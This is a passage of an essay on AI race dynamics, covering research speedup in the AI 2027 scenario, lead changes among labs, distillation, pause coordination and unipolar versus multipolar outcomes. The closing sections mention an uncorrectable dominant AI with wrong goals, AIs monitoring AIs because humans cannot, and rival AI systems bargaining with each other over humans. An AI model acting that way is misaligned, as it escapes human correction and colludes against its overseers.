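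The outcome depends on a few assumptions, most importantly how much AI speeds up research. At fifty times the ordinary pace, three months produce about twelve years of progress. At four times, the scenario's figure for the spring of 2027, they produce one year. In the scenario, the last version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 triples it at the start of 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, which is roughly consistent with the scenario, although the estimate was uncertain and measured progress on tests rather than algorithms. There is no evidence yet of anything like the scenario's later jump from three to fifty.

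The story also depends on one theft, without which DeepCent would be much further behind and the committee could pause with less fear. Distillation plays almost no part, because the models that matter are never sold. The safer ending requires researchers to solve in a few months a problem that has been open for years. If solving it took two years, a three-month lead would not help, and both endings would look much alike.

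The scenario also allows OpenBrain a comfortable lead over the other American companies. In 2026 the real leaders were not so fortunate.

### The nearest rival

Most of the evidence in this debate concerns Chinese followers, which lag by months and learn a good deal from American models. But a leader's nearest rival is usually another American company, which doesn't need to copy because it has its own chips, researchers and unreleased models. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of lead among the top developers from February 2024 to June 2026, and a leader typically kept its place for about seven weeks.

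Seven weeks is a short lead even when progress is fast. It amounts to a factor of 1.3 in capability if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 3 if it doubles every month. The true gap may be smaller, because release timing alone can produce a lead. If two companies improve at the same pace and each releases a model every fourteen weeks, but at alternate times, they will trade the lead every seven weeks without either being ahead in any lasting sense.

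On the other hand, the count covers only public models. A company could lose first place on the public rankings every two months while its best internal model stayed ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have been rising faster than OpenAI's, and METR found hints that Anthropic was speeding up more than the field as a whole. If a private lead helps a company pull further ahead, first place on the public rankings should change hands less often, and outsiders could watch for that.

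Blocking distillation has little effect on the gaps between the leading companies. If it roughly doubled the Chinese lag, as the estimates suggest, it would leave fewer competitors close behind the leaders, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be as close to one another as before. The result could be one dominant country with several strong companies inside it, and whether that is unipolar or multipolar depends on whether one counts countries or companies. It would be a large change for China and for anyone who relies on open-weight models.

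Having several leaders also makes copying easier, because a follower can use whichever model on sale is best at each task. Axios describes Fugu Ultra, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that switches between publicly available models from different developers. Sakana, which sells the system, claims that it can reach the level of Mythos this way.

### Can a leader spend its lead on slowing down?

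Many people want the United States to stay ahead so that it has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner says a healthy lead gives democracies a "margin of error" during the most dangerous period. Others argue that slowing down is too risky for anyone. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts." 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, which would shorten the lead he was worried about.

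How long a leader can stop depends on the follower's forward-looking lag and on who else stops:

| Who slows down | Who keeps going | Roughly how long before someone draws level |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Other American leaders | Weeks |
| All the leading American companies | Chinese developers | 4 to 8 months |
| The same, with distillation blocked | Chinese developers | About a year |
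| American and Chinese developers | Everyone else | No good estimate |

The second row combines the measured lags with the projection that Chinese models would need another five to eight months from July 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview. The third row uses the estimate that China would be about thirteen months behind without distillation. Every row holds the follower's speed constant while the leader waits.

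That assumption is probably too pessimistic for the leader, because a follower that copies slows down as it gets close. In Nelson and Phelps's catch-up model, if a leader is six months ahead and 2.8 times as capable when it stops, a follower that only copies still trails by a factor of 1.6 six months later and never overtakes. If half of the follower's growth had come from its own research, it would pass the leader after about nine months. The more a follower depends on distillation, the longer a pause can safely last, so anyone planning a pause would benefit from an accurate estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from distillation.

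Anthropic has made this reasoning part of its policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense for a single company, because pausing lets another developer, which may be less careful, take the lead. But if the lead changes hands every seven weeks, developers will seldom have a significant lead, and a rule that each follows separately will produce few pauses, if any.

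Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) tries to get around this. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordination within the industry would move the leaders from the first row of the table to the second, and a global agreement would move them to the last. The evaluators matter to both because, without them, a company cannot tell whether a rival has stopped development or only stopped announcing its progress, and it will not slow down for long on the rival's word alone.

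Each of these steps depends on an agreement with China, which is the hardest to get. Coordination among American companies gains months, but Chinese developers would use those months, and the American government would come under pressure to end the pause. Limits on chips and distillation would gain more time without China's agreement, but they would also give China a reason to refuse an agreement.

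Copying might also slow the race. The blogger ignacyr (2026) argues in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* that distillation weakens the incentive to come first, because a company can stay weeks or months behind for a fraction of the cost. But he inferred the saving from lower prices, which is weak evidence. Leaders so far have kept racing, and have responded to distillation by hiding more of their models' reasoning and keeping some models internal.

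### What people hope and fear from each outcome

A single dominant actor could end the race. It could take its time over safety and stop others from building dangerous systems. Kokotajlo imagined a cautious winner helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects. Bostrom calls a world with one ultimate decision-maker a singleton. The decision-maker could be a democratic world government or a tyranny, and it might interfere very little beyond preventing catastrophes.

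The fear about a single dominant actor is that nobody could correct its mistakes or remove it. If that actor is an AI with the wrong goals, humanity could not recover. If it is a company or a small group of officials, the world depends on their remaining decent when no one can make them. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* questions whether a country that seeks this kind of power is assuming that its own values suit everyone else. When Yudkowsky described an AI that would act on the combined considered wishes of humanity, Hanson answered that many people would still see an attempt to build it as an act of war against them.

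If several actors have similar strength, each can check the others, and one project's failure would not necessarily determine the whole outcome. Some people hope the same will be true of AI systems. In a 2007 talk quoted by a member of the reading group, computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said that people probably could not monitor AIs that think much faster than humans do, but that "AIs could monitor AIs" under a shared set of laws.

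The corresponding fear is haste, because developers that are weeks apart have little time to test a model properly, and a careful company's AI has to compete with those of careless ones. Dangerous skills also spread. 80,000 Hours warns people to expect whatever worries them in the most powerful American model to appear in a Chinese one about six months later, often in a form that anyone can download. Governments that fear falling behind might attack first.

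Having several developers also protects people less than it seems to if the AI systems turn out to be the actors that matter. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, two rival countries each build such a system, and the two systems find it easier to bargain with each other than with anyone else.
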